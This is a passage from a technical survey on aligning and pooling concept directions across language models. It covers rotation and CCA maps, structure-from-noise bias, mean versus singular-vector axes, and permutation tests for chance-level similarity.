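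Gower called the average the "consensus", a name that can also mislead. Dijksterhuis and Gower (1991), in *The Interpretation of Generalized Procrustes Analysis and Allied Methods*, call the name unfortunate because the average may hide widely differing views, and they recommend "group average" instead. A pooled axis can hide disagreement in the same way, because one exists for any set of models. Kim and Han's five models have one even though Gemma's factual direction points slightly away from the others.

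### Rotation for stitching, CCA for retrieval

Multi-set CCA gives up the rotations and looks for linear maps $\Phi_m$ that make the models agree as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\{\Phi_m\}}\sum_{i<j}\lVert X_i\Phi_i-X_j\Phi_j\rVert_F^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_m\Phi_m^{\top}\Phi_m=I.$$

The constraint prevents the maps from shrinking everything to zero. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) formulate the problem this way in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* and compare it with generalized Procrustes analysis. They argue that rotations suit stitching, where a component trained on one model, such as a classifier, is used with another. Rotations preserve each model's geometry, so the structure the component was trained on is still there. Retrieval only needs matching texts to be close together. CCA can improve it by suppressing whatever is specific to one model, but this distorts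 that model's geometry.

Their results support the claim about retrieval. They embedded translated TED talks with a different model for each language and searched for each sentence's translation.

| Method | Precision at 1, 3 languages (%) | 5 languages (%) | 10 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 57.1 | 47.1 | 43.0 |
| Generalized Procrustes analysis | 57.2 | 47.4 | 43.3 |
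| Multi-set CCA | 62.8 | 53.1 | 48.7 |
| Generalized Procrustes plus correction | 63.7 | 55.3 | 50.3 |

The correction in the last row is a small neural network, shared by all the models, that moves each model's vector for a text towards the average of all the models' vectors for that text. It generalised to new sentences, but it is trained to make the models' vectors agree, so researchers should not use it to test whether the models agree.

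Achara and colleagues did not include CCA in their stitching experiments, so the claim that it is worse for stitching rests on the geometric argument. They did find that CCA was more sensitive to wrong pairings than generalized Procrustes analysis. Its retrieval accuracy fell further when they shuffled 75 per cent of the training sentences in three languages.

Multi-set CCA also inherits the correlations that CCA finds in unrelated data. If every $X_m$ has full rank, the models have at least

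$$\sum_m d_m-(M-1)\,n$$

independent directions along which all $M$ sets of scores can match perfectly, whenever this number is positive. Four models of width 4,096 and 5,000 prompts would have at least 1,384 such directions, even if the hidden states were random numbers.

With generalized Procrustes analysis, the agreement between two models can depend on which others are in the pool. Achara and colleagues trained two image classifiers mostly on edge drawings, and a direct rotation between them worked badly on ordinary photographs. Adding classifiers trained on photographs to the shared space steadily improved transfer between the weak pair. This is useful for stitching, but a study of concept axes should therefore report how its cosines change when one model is removed from the pool. Researchers can also add a new model without changing the existing maps by fitting only its rotation to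 the fixed average. In Achara and colleagues' tests, this worked slightly better than separate pairwise rotations but less well than refitting the whole space.

### Concept differences under separately fitted rotations

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence here that concept directions really agree, because it tested its maps on different concepts from those used to fit them. The study compared 25 vision models and 19 language models. It represented each concept, such as "dog" or "cat", by the average vector of its examples. The difference between two such averages is a concept direction, with the second concept as the opposite of the first.

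Shang and colleagues reduced each model to 500 principal components, whitened them and fitted a rotation for each pair of models on 10,000 concepts. They then measured the cosine between the two models' difference vectors for 10,000 pairs of other concepts. The mean cosine was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. For individual texts rather than concept averages, the mean between language models was 0.73, and untrained networks scored close to zero.

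The 0.91 is more convincing than Kim and Han's 0.79 because whitening gives all 500 dimensions equal weight, so a few dominant directions cannot produce the agreement. It may still somewhat overstate how well the models agree. Shang and colleagues split the concepts at random, so two breeds of dog could fall on opposite sides of the split. Most of the concepts are also things one can photograph, and directions for honesty or refusal might agree less across models.

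They also conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than the inputs' positions, because the cosine between two language models' vectors for the same concept was only 0.36. But they added each model's average back before computing this figure. Without the averages, the cosine between positions would be about the same as the cosine between differences, so the gap mostly reflects the averages.

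Shang and colleagues also tested how a map's flexibility affects the score, using synthetic data with a known level of agreement. With a rotation, the score was off by 0.004 on average. With an unrestricted linear map, it was too high by 0.063 on average, and was 0.151 when the true value was 0.1. The linear map probably gave more weight to the dimensions it could predict best. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because there were 50,000 points for fitting and only 64 dimensions.

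### Structure from noise

Aligning data to a template and then averaging can reproduce the template even if the data contain nothing but noise. Structural biologists call this "Einstein from noise". If researchers shift thousands of images of pure noise so that each best matches a portrait of Einstein, then average them, the result resembles the portrait. The problem was central to a dispute over a structure of an HIV molecule published in 2013. Critics asked whether the microscope images contained any molecules at all. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) proves that the average is positively correlated with the template whatever the statistical properties of the noise.

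The simplest case needs only signs. Take a template and a set of unrelated random vectors, all with 100 dimensions, and reverse every vector whose dot product with the template is negative. Each vector now has a slightly positive overlap with the template. The overlaps add up when we average the vectors, while everything else tends to cancel. For $M$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, the cosine between the average and the template is about

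$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi(d-1)/(2M)}}.$$

| Number of random vectors | Cosine of their average with the template, signs matched |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 |

Because of the sign changes, averaging more vectors makes the false result look more convincing. Without them, the cosine would have a typical size of 0.1 no matter how many vectors we averaged.

A rotation has far more freedom than a sign. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, analysed what happens when researchers rotate sets of pure noise onto a fixed template and average them. Let the template be a matrix $T$ with singular value decomposition $T=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and let the entries of each noise matrix $X$ be independent standard normal numbers. Their theorem states that the expected average after alignment is

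$$U\,\Sigma'\,V^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma'$ is diagonal and has positive entries exactly where $\Sigma$ does. The average thus has the template's own principal directions, and only the amount of stretching along each one can differ. If the nonzero singular values of $T$ are all equal, the expected average is an exact multiple of $T$.

The reason is that the fitted rotation maximises overlap with the template:

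$$\big\langle \mathbb{E}[\hat R X],\,T\big\rangle=\mathbb{E}\,\max_R\,\langle RX,\,T\rangle=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert XT^{\top}\rVert_*>0.$$

If the rotation did not depend on the noise, the expected overlap would be zero.

In a simulation, Yin and Ling used a three-dimensional shape of Mickey Mouse's head, made of 4,000 points, as the template. They aligned about 10,000 clouds of noise to it and averaged them. The head was visible in the average, which had a cosine of about 0.9 with the template. If the template has enough independent directions, a weak real signal of strength $\eta$ changes the expected average only by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$, so a strength of 0.1 has an effect on the order of 0.01.

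### When this threatens a concept axis

Studies of concept axes pool perhaps ten models rather than 10,000, but rotations in thousands of dimensions fit noise much more closely than rotations in three. Suppose each unrelated model reaches a fit of $s$ with the reference model, and what remains is independent from model to model. The average of $M$ such models then has a cosine with the reference of about

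$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+(1-s^2)/M}}.$$

With ten texts per dimension, rotations fitted to pure noise give an $s$ of about 0.27, and averaging ten models raises the cosine to 0.66. With one text per dimension, $s$ is 0.75 and averaging raises the cosine to 0.96. If researchers build the concept directions from the same texts, the pooled axis has roughly these averaged cosines with the reference model's own direction.

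Fitting the rotations on the concept directions themselves is even worse. Ten unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so a rotation can map them almost exactly onto another ten unrelated directions. The models would then seem to share all ten concepts, whatever their hidden states contained.

Matching signs alone is nearly harmless with so few models, because ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give an average with a cosine of only 0.04. Sign matching is also unnecessary for a difference of means, since the texts with and without the concept determine which way the direction points.

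The danger disappears if researchers fit the maps on separate neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. The rotations then do not depend on the errors in the concept directions, so independent errors average towards zero as the number of models grows. Fitting on neutral text does not remove a confound in concept texts that all the models read, or the apparent similarity of concepts that share a few dominant directions. Choosing the layer or the penalty by how well the concept directions agree brings back some of the bias.

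Yin and Ling's theorem covers a single alignment to a fixed template. Generalized Procrustes analysis replaces the template with the average and aligns again, so it can also fit each model to noise in the others. Separate neutral text is therefore just as necessary when there is no reference model.

### Permutation tests from sensory science

Food researchers faced the same question when they used generalized Procrustes analysis to compare tasters. In free choice profiling, each taster scores the same products using their own list of words, so the columns of one taster's table do not correspond to those of another's. Researchers can still rotate the tables onto their average, but they need to know whether the tables agree more than rotation alone would make them.

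Researchers can answer this with a permutation test. They shuffle the products separately in each taster's table, repeat the whole analysis and record how much of the variation the group average explains. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

But the meaning of a significant result depends on the null hypothesis, which also determines which data to shuffle. In *Permutation tests for Generalized Procrustes Analysis*, Xiong, Blot and colleagues (2008) criticised an earlier test by Wakeling for not stating an explicit null hypothesis, which left readers to interpret a "significant consensus" in different ways. They proposed a test modelled on the analysis of variance, with separate null hypotheses for the effects of the products, the tasters and their interaction.

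For a pooled concept axis, models replace the tasters and texts replace the products. Shuffling the paired inputs separately in each model tests whether the models arrange those texts alike. A significant result would be unsurprising for language models, and researchers would learn little about truthfulness from it. To test the concept, they can keep the maps from neutral text and separately shuffle each model's labels for which texts show the concept. They then extract, map and pool the directions again.

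Xiong and colleagues note that a permutation test assumes only exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis every reordering is equally likely. Texts from the same template can violate this assumption. If each truthful statement has a false partner that differs in one word, the test should swap labels only within pairs. Shuffling all the labels freely would sometimes give both statements in a pair the same label. Differences in topic would then no longer cancel, and the chance level would be that of a noisier experiment than the real one.

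## Reducing the aligned directions to one axis

After mapping, researchers have one unit vector per model, all in the same space. To get a single axis, they usually average the vectors or take the first singular vector of their stack. Both methods place the axis as close as possible to its input vectors. Each model's direction therefore tends to have a fairly high cosine with the axis, even if the models have nothing in common. For four unrelated models, the cosine is typically 0.5.

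### The mean and the first singular vector

Let $u_1,\dots,u_M$ be the mapped unit directions and $A$ the matrix with these vectors as rows. The mean axis is their sum scaled to length one. It is the unit vector with the largest sum of cosines with the $u_m$. The first right singular vector of $A$, $v_1$, is the unit vector with the largest sum of *squared* cosines. That sum is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of $A$'s largest singular value.

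Kim and Han use the mean because averaging reduces the noise in each model's direction and, if the directions are aligned, estimates the centre of their cluster. The second reason applies only if the directions form a cluster.

The first singular vector is also an average, but a weighted one:

$$v_1=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\sum_m (u_m^{\top}v_1)\,u_m.$$

Each model's weight in the first singular vector is proportional to its direction's cosine with that vector, so models whose directions are close to the majority's get more weight. Suppose two models' directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and a third has a cosine of 0.2 with both. The three directions have cosines of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.60 with the mean axis, but 0.93, 0.93 and 0.42 with the first singular vector.

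A large cluster can completely determine the first singular vector. Suppose five models have pairwise cosines of 0.9, three others also have pairwise cosines of 0.9, and the two groups are perpendicular. The first singular vector then has a cosine of 0.96 with each of the five and 0 with each of the three. The root-mean-square cosine across all eight is 0.76, which is high enough to hide the fact that the axis is perpendicular to three of them. The mean axis has cosines of 0.82 and 0.50 with the two groups. If the group sizes were reversed, the first singular vector would switch entirely to the second group, while the mean axis would move only part of the way.

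### Signs

The first singular vector depends on squared cosines, so it treats a direction and its reverse alike. If two models have exactly opposite directions, their mean is zero and defines no axis, but the singular vector fits both perfectly.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage of the singular vector, because opposite directions could cancel out in a mean. But for concept directions, the labels fix the sign. If one model's direction points the other way after mapping, either the models disagree or the map has failed, and the score should fall. Researchers should therefore not reverse individual directions to make them match.

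The axis itself does need a sign, because software returns $v_1$ or $-v_1$ arbitrarily. Lim and colleagues choose the sign that makes the average dot product with the input directions positive. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, instead scores labelled texts and reverses the axis if those without the concept score higher on average. With either rule, researchers should report signed cosines, because absolute values would hide a model whose direction points the wrong way.

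### Centring the stack

Principal component analysis (PCA) normally centres the data by subtracting the average row before finding the direction of greatest variance. In a stack of concept directions, the average row is what the models share, so centring removes what the researchers want to find. Suppose two models have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The first singular vector of the uncentred stack is (1, 0), the same as the mean axis. Centring leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), so the first principal component is (0, 1), the axis along which the models differ.

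The same problem can arise when researchers extract a direction from pairs of texts within one model. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the two texts in every pair differ by the same vector. The mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly, but PCA cannot, because it finds the direction in which the differences vary most, and here they do not vary. One of the two PCA methods in *EasySteer* avoids the problem by centring each pair on its midpoint. This leaves two opposite vectors per pair, whose average is already zero, so subtracting the mean does not remove the shared direction.

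Centring is useful if researchers keep the mean as a separate term. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) represents each steering vector as the average vector plus a combination of principal components of what remains after subtracting that average. Applying this to several models would give a pooled axis and a description of how each model differs from it.

Even a valid principal component may describe a different concept from the intended one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares two directions for separating a model's default persona from the characters it can play, a difference of means and the first principal component of the characters' vectors. The cosine similarity between them was above 0.60 at every layer of three models and above 0.71 at the middle layers. The paper recommends the difference of means for other models, because their first principal component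 may not be the same axis.

The mean is the better default for pooling. It gives every model equal weight, takes the directions' signs into account, and does not depend on whether the software centres the data. If all the directions agree reasonably well, the choice of method makes little difference.

### Why the cosine with the axis cannot be low

The root-mean-square cosine between the $M$ directions and their first singular vector is

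$$\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(u_m^{\top}v_1)^2}=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt M}.$$

This value is never below $1/\sqrt M$. If the axis is one of the models' own directions, say $u_1$, its squared cosine with itself is 1 and the other squared cosines cannot be negative, so the sum is at least 1. The first singular vector gives the largest sum, which is $\sigma_1^2$, so $\sigma_1^2\ge 1$.

The minimum is 0.58 for three models, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. It occurs when all the directions are perpendicular to each other, and random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly are.

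The mean axis has almost the same problem. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine over all pairs of models, the average cosine with the mean axis is exactly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,\bar c}{M}},$$

which is $1/\sqrt M$ when $\bar c=0$. It can be lower only if the directions tend to point in opposite ways.

The typical value for unrelated directions can be higher still if they lie in only about ten dimensions, as the concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues effectively do. Four random directions in ten dimensions would have a root-mean-square cosine of roughly 0.65 with their first singular vector, because that vector is fitted to any chance alignment among them. Their average cosine with the mean axis would stay near 0.5, which is another reason to prefer the mean.

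Leaving out the model being tested removes the problem. The leave-one-out cosine is the cosine between one model's direction and an axis built only from the others. For unrelated directions with no common bias, it averages zero, however many models there are. If every pair of directions has the same cosine $c$, it equals

$$\frac{c\sqrt{M-1}}{\sqrt{1+(M-2)\,c}}.$$

The next table shows how much agreement a cosine of 0.72 with the axis implies under this assumption.

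| Models in the pool | Cosine if unrelated | Pairwise cosine implied by 0.72 | Leave-one-out cosine implied by 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

### An "unsafe" direction in seven models

An undated blog note, *Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, reports a cosine of about 0.72 for such an axis. Its author calls it a research sketch. The results are preliminary, but the note is a useful example because it follows the whole pooling procedure with very few models.

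The note covers three small Pythia models and four larger ones: LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the author computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state on 300 safe prompts from the average on 300 unsafe ones. The author then used ridge maps, fitted on 3,000 harmless instructions, to convert these directions into the space of a reference model (Pythia-1B for the small group and LLaMA-3-8B for the large one). Finally, the author stacked each group's converted directions and took the first singular vector as that group's "universal" axis.

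The author takes the average cosine of 0.72 as evidence of a shared axis. If we treat this average as a root mean square and assume equal pairwise cosines, it implies a pairwise cosine of about 0.36 and a leave-one-out cosine of about 0.47 for the four larger models. For the three Pythia models, the figures are 0.28 and 0.35. These values are well above what random directions would give in the full space. But ridge maps can also push unrelated directions into the same few dimensions, and the note doesn't include unrelated concepts as a comparison, which would show how much of the agreement comes from the maps.

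The author also tested how well each axis separates safe from unsafe prompts.

| Model | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, shared axis |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The shared axis did worse than the model's own direction in five of the seven models, although the note concludes that it matches or beats the models' own directions overall. The two models that improved, Pythia-410M and Mistral-7B, had the lowest scores in their groups with their own directions. Their gains are better evidence of a shared direction than the cosine of 0.72, because a model's own contribution to the axis could not by itself make the axis better than that model's own direction. All seven models contributed to their group's axis,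 so these scores don't show how the axis would perform on an unseen model.

LLaMA-2-13B's AUROC of 0.23 means that safe prompts usually scored as more unsafe than unsafe ones. Reversing the axis would give 0.77, so the axis separates the prompts, but in the wrong order. The note says this happened despite a high cosine with the axis and suggests that LLaMA-2's different safety training is the cause.

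That explanation is incomplete, because a positive cosine should normally prevent this result. If we map LLaMA-2's hidden states into the shared space and score them along the axis, the unsafe prompts' average score minus the safe prompts' average equals the dot product of the axis with LLaMA-2's unscaled mapped direction. A positive cosine therefore means that unsafe prompts score higher on average, which usually puts the AUROC above 0.5. The result could come from a reversed sign, a few extreme scores, different test prompts, or a rule for carrying the axis back to LLaMA-2 that doesn't match the forward map. The note has too little detail to tell which, but signed cosines and a plot of the scores would probably be enough.

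### What to report instead

Pairwise cosines show agreement between models most directly. Four models have only six pairs, so there is no reason to report just the average cosine. Kim and Han published all of theirs, so readers can see that Gemma is an exception. The other four models have an average pairwise cosine of 0.79, which corresponds to a leave-one-out cosine of about 0.85 if all six pairs are equal, though anchor coordinates may inflate both figures.

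Researchers should also report all the singular values. Their squares add up to $M$, so dividing each square by $M$ gives the share of the stack's total squared length along that singular direction. In the example with groups of five and three models, the squared singular values are 4.6, 2.8 and six values of 0.1. If all eight models had a pairwise cosine of about 0.51, the squared values would be 4.6 and seven values of about 0.49. The first value is the same in both cases, so readers need the other values to tell them apart.

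This check is older than the work on language models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) looked for a gender direction in word embeddings, using ten differences such as *she* minus *he*. One component explained most of the variance in these differences. For ten random unit vectors, the variance explained fell much more gradually from one component to the next.

But random vectors are a weak baseline. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) also tried pairs in which only one word was gendered, such as "chair" and "woman". They projected the whole vocabulary onto the space spanned by ten such differences and still found one dominant direction, though it was weaker than with proper gender pairs. Pairs of random words showed no significant drop after the first direction. A dominant component can therefore arise because all the differences have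 something in common, even if the pairs do not express the intended contrast.

Lim and colleagues used singular values to look for a common direction within individual models for abstention, which means declining to answer because a question has no reliable answer. They extracted three directions per model, one each from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The first singular vector accounted for 55 to 67 per cent of the total squared length, compared with the 33 per cent that three perpendicular directions would give. The mean and the first singular vector had a cosine of at least 0.99, as expected when all the directions point roughly the same way.

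The three directions had cosines of 0.60 to 0.88 with the shared axis but only 0.24 to 0.57 with one another. Lim and colleagues mention this gap when they argue that the axis captures a common component. But directions with equal pairwise cosines below 1 are always closer to their mean than to one another, so the gap is not evidence of a common component. The 55 to 67 per cent implies average pairwise cosines of about 0.33 to 0.51 and leave-one-out cosines of about 0.40 to 0.58. Lim and colleagues point out that the method returns a leading component "even for weakly related inputs", so they treat the axis as a candidate and test it by steering.

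### Separating emotion, model and source

Concept directions can disagree because they were extracted from different material, as well as from different models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies both. It studies six emotions in three models that read both text and images, using material from seven sources: three sets of machine-written stories, two collections of photographed faces, synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. This gives 126 emotion vectors.

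They used generalized Procrustes analysis to fit rotations on neutral faces, then applied the rotations to the emotion vectors. They then averaged each emotion's vectors over all models and sources to get a consensus vector, and split the total variance into parts.

| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.326 |
| Model | 0.004 |
| Text or image | 0.003 |
| Everything else | 0.668 |

The model share of 0.004 measures whether one model's vectors are all shifted in the same direction, whatever the emotion, so it does not show that the models agree. Xing and colleagues had already subtracted the average over the six emotions within each model and source, which removes nearly all of any such shift. If the models disagreed about anger in one way and about fear in another, the disagreement would fall under "everything else", along with differences between sources of the same type. Xing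 and colleagues warn that the small shares do not rule out differences of this kind.

The emotion share is more informative about agreement. It was 0.42 to 0.47 within each model and fell to 0.326 when all three were combined. If the models had nothing in common after alignment, their three vectors for each emotion would be perpendicular, and averaging them would have cut the share to about 0.15. Assuming that all pairs of models agree equally well, the actual share implies a cosine of about 0.59 between two models' source-averaged vectors for the same emotion. With rotations fitted on generic photographs instead of faces, the emotion share was 0.308 and the implied cosine about 0.53.

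Even within a single model, more than half of the variance came from something other than emotion, mostly differences between sources. These shares imply an average cosine of only about 0.36 between vectors for the same emotion from two sources. Changing the source also altered the relations among the six emotions more than changing the model did. The median rank correlation between tables of distances was 0.95 for two models with the same source, but 0.66 for two sources in the same model.

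An axis pooled over many models but built from one set of texts can therefore reflect the quirks of those texts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found a similar effect when two language models wrote texts for the same six concepts from identical prompts. The two sets of directions had an average cosine of 0.667. The paper recommends either reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging the direction over several writers.

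### When a subspace fits better

Researchers may need more than one axis when a concept has several parts or when the models form groups. They can then keep the first $k$ singular vectors, which span a subspace, and measure how much of each direction lies inside it. Xing and colleagues subtracted the average of their six consensus vectors from each one and kept the span of the results, which has at most five dimensions. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's own emotion vectors into the part inside this subspace and the remainder, and scaled both to length one. Adding the part inside the subspace raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 5.39, compared with 4.96 for the original vector and 1.00 for the remainder. Qwen3-VL was only one of the three models used to build the subspace.

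Refusal also seems to have several parts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted eleven refusal directions from Gemma-2-9B, for cases ranging from harmful requests to questions too vague to answer. The cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing information or abilities. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the directions' average cosine with the mean axis would be 0.74, so a high average does not rule out such clusters.

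Whether the clusters matter depends on how the axis will be used. Steering along any of the eleven directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts similarly, though the refusals differed in style. Removing the safety direction from the hidden states almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in the other cluster. A single direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds of prompt suppressed refusal broadly. One balanced axis may therefore be enough to turn refusal up or down, but a subspace is better for distinguishing kinds of refusal or comparing them between models.

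The number of dimensions needed can also vary between models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that one component dominated the differences between gendered words in four language models, but that two components seemed to capture gender better in Mistral-7B. Reducing every model to one dimension could make Mistral-7B look less similar to the others than it is.

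The subspace spanned by the first $k$ singular vectors of $M$ unit directions always captures at least $k/M$ of their total squared length, so two dimensions capture at least half for four models, even if the models are unrelated. To decide whether a second dimension is worthwhile, researchers can build the subspace from all models but one and measure how much of the remaining model's direction lies inside it. Adding a dimension can never lower this amount, so the second dimension is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the gain from the same procedure with directions for unrelated concepts. With only three or four models, this test has little power, and listing the pairwise cosines is more informative than choosing a number of dimensions.

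## Testing agreement against chance and counting independent models

A leave-one-out cosine of 0.5 can be strong evidence that models agree or no evidence at all, depending on what the same procedure gives for unrelated data. The number of models pooled into the axis can also be misleading, because ten models descended from two base models provide little more evidence than two independent models.

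### How width and depth raise similarity scores

Researchers have argued most about chance levels in the debate over the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, neural networks converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Gröger and colleagues showed that common similarity measures give large models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common, because large models are wider and deeper.

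To see the effect of width, suppose the hidden states of two models on $n$ texts are independent noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The true cross-covariance is zero, but each entry of the measured one is an average over a limited number of texts. Gröger and colleagues prove that the squared entries add up, on average, to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_A\,d_B}{n-1}.$$

CKA divides this total by a measure of each model's similarity to itself. For pure noise from two models of equal width $d$, compared on $n$ texts, the result is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.80 with 1,024 texts and a width of 4,096.

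Real hidden states have most of their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. The effective number of dimensions, $D=(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, then replaces $d$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th main direction. If the variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, $D$ is only about 48 at a width of 4,096, and the chance level of CKA is about 0.04.

Width also inflates CKA when two models do share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured value climbs towards 1 as the models get wider while the number of texts stays fixed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to tell whether one model descends from another, also found that CKA overestimates similarity in wide models with few samples, and that the debiased version corrects this. Neighbour overlap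 avoids the problem because its chance level for $k$ neighbours, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width.

Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the chance scores of $Q$ layer pairs are independent and normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best one is on average about

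$$\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln Q}-\frac{\ln\ln Q+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln Q}}\right).$$

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. The approximation gives 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and an exact calculation gives 3.2.

| Independent layer pairs searched | Expected best score by luck (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
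| 10,000 | 3.9 |

If the concept directions effectively lie in 100 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest of 1,000 independent ones would be about 0.3. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so a real search makes fewer independent comparisons, but finding out how many requires running the search on shuffled data.

### The permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling. They keep model A's hidden states in order, shuffle the texts in model B and recompute the similarity. If the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of B, search all the pairs again and record the new best. With $K$ shuffles, an observed score $s$ and shuffled scores $s^{(k)}$, the p-value is

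$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k: s^{(k)}\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

They also define a calibrated score. Let $\tau$ be the value that marks the top 5 per cent of the shuffled and observed scores taken together. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the best CKA is 0.60 and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. Any score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

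When the reported score is the best among many layer pairs, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best pair. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest score, scores for pure noise still rose with the number of layers.

A permutation test does not prevent a search from picking a layer for the wrong reason. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared five models' distances between 160 prose texts, using two sets of texts. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.90 and 0.93 at the embedding layer, where the models have not yet processed the text and the agreement comes from shared words. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers and rose to about 0.65 at the end. A search for the layer with the highest agreement would pick the embedding layer, and the result would pass the test because the overlap in words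 is real. Researchers should therefore exclude the earliest layers before searching.

The same study shows why a p-value cannot replace the score. The shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so even a correlation of 0.33 is highly significant, though it is half the value at the final layer.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, and reduced the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence of convergence in overall geometry. However, the calibrated CKA correlation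 is still above zero. All the language models also came from three families, so differences between families could account for part of any trend.

Other researchers dispute both parts of this conclusion. You et al. found that their global spanning-tree scores still grew with model size under the same calibration. They argue that Gröger et al. compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them.

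Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between models of the same kind stayed stable, as did the overlap between vision and language models when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently.

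They also found that the link with ability weakens for newer language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between exam score and neighbour overlap was 0.26 and 0.46 on two datasets with short captions, but 0.66 on one with detailed, human-written descriptions, with or without calibration. The correlation was still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the difference.

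Most of this debate is about comparing vision models with language models, which have much less in common than two language models do. Herbst and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and a text-embedding model, compared with at most 0.14 between Qwen3-8B and a vision model on the same data. A test that shuffles whole texts is therefore too easy for two language models to pass.

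### Which shuffle tests which claim

A null is a version of the data in which the claim is false by construction. Different claims need different nulls.

| What to randomise | Claim the null tests | What could still explain a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of texts between models | The models arrange the texts alike | Shared structure unrelated to the concept |
| Concept labels | The agreement depends on the labelled contrast | A confound between the two sets of texts |
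| Directions, drawn with the data's covariance | The agreement exceeds what crowding into a few directions produces | A property that most concept directions share |
| The concept itself | The axis is specific to this concept | A close neighbour missing from the comparison |
| The models' weights | Training produced the agreement | Any of the explanations above |

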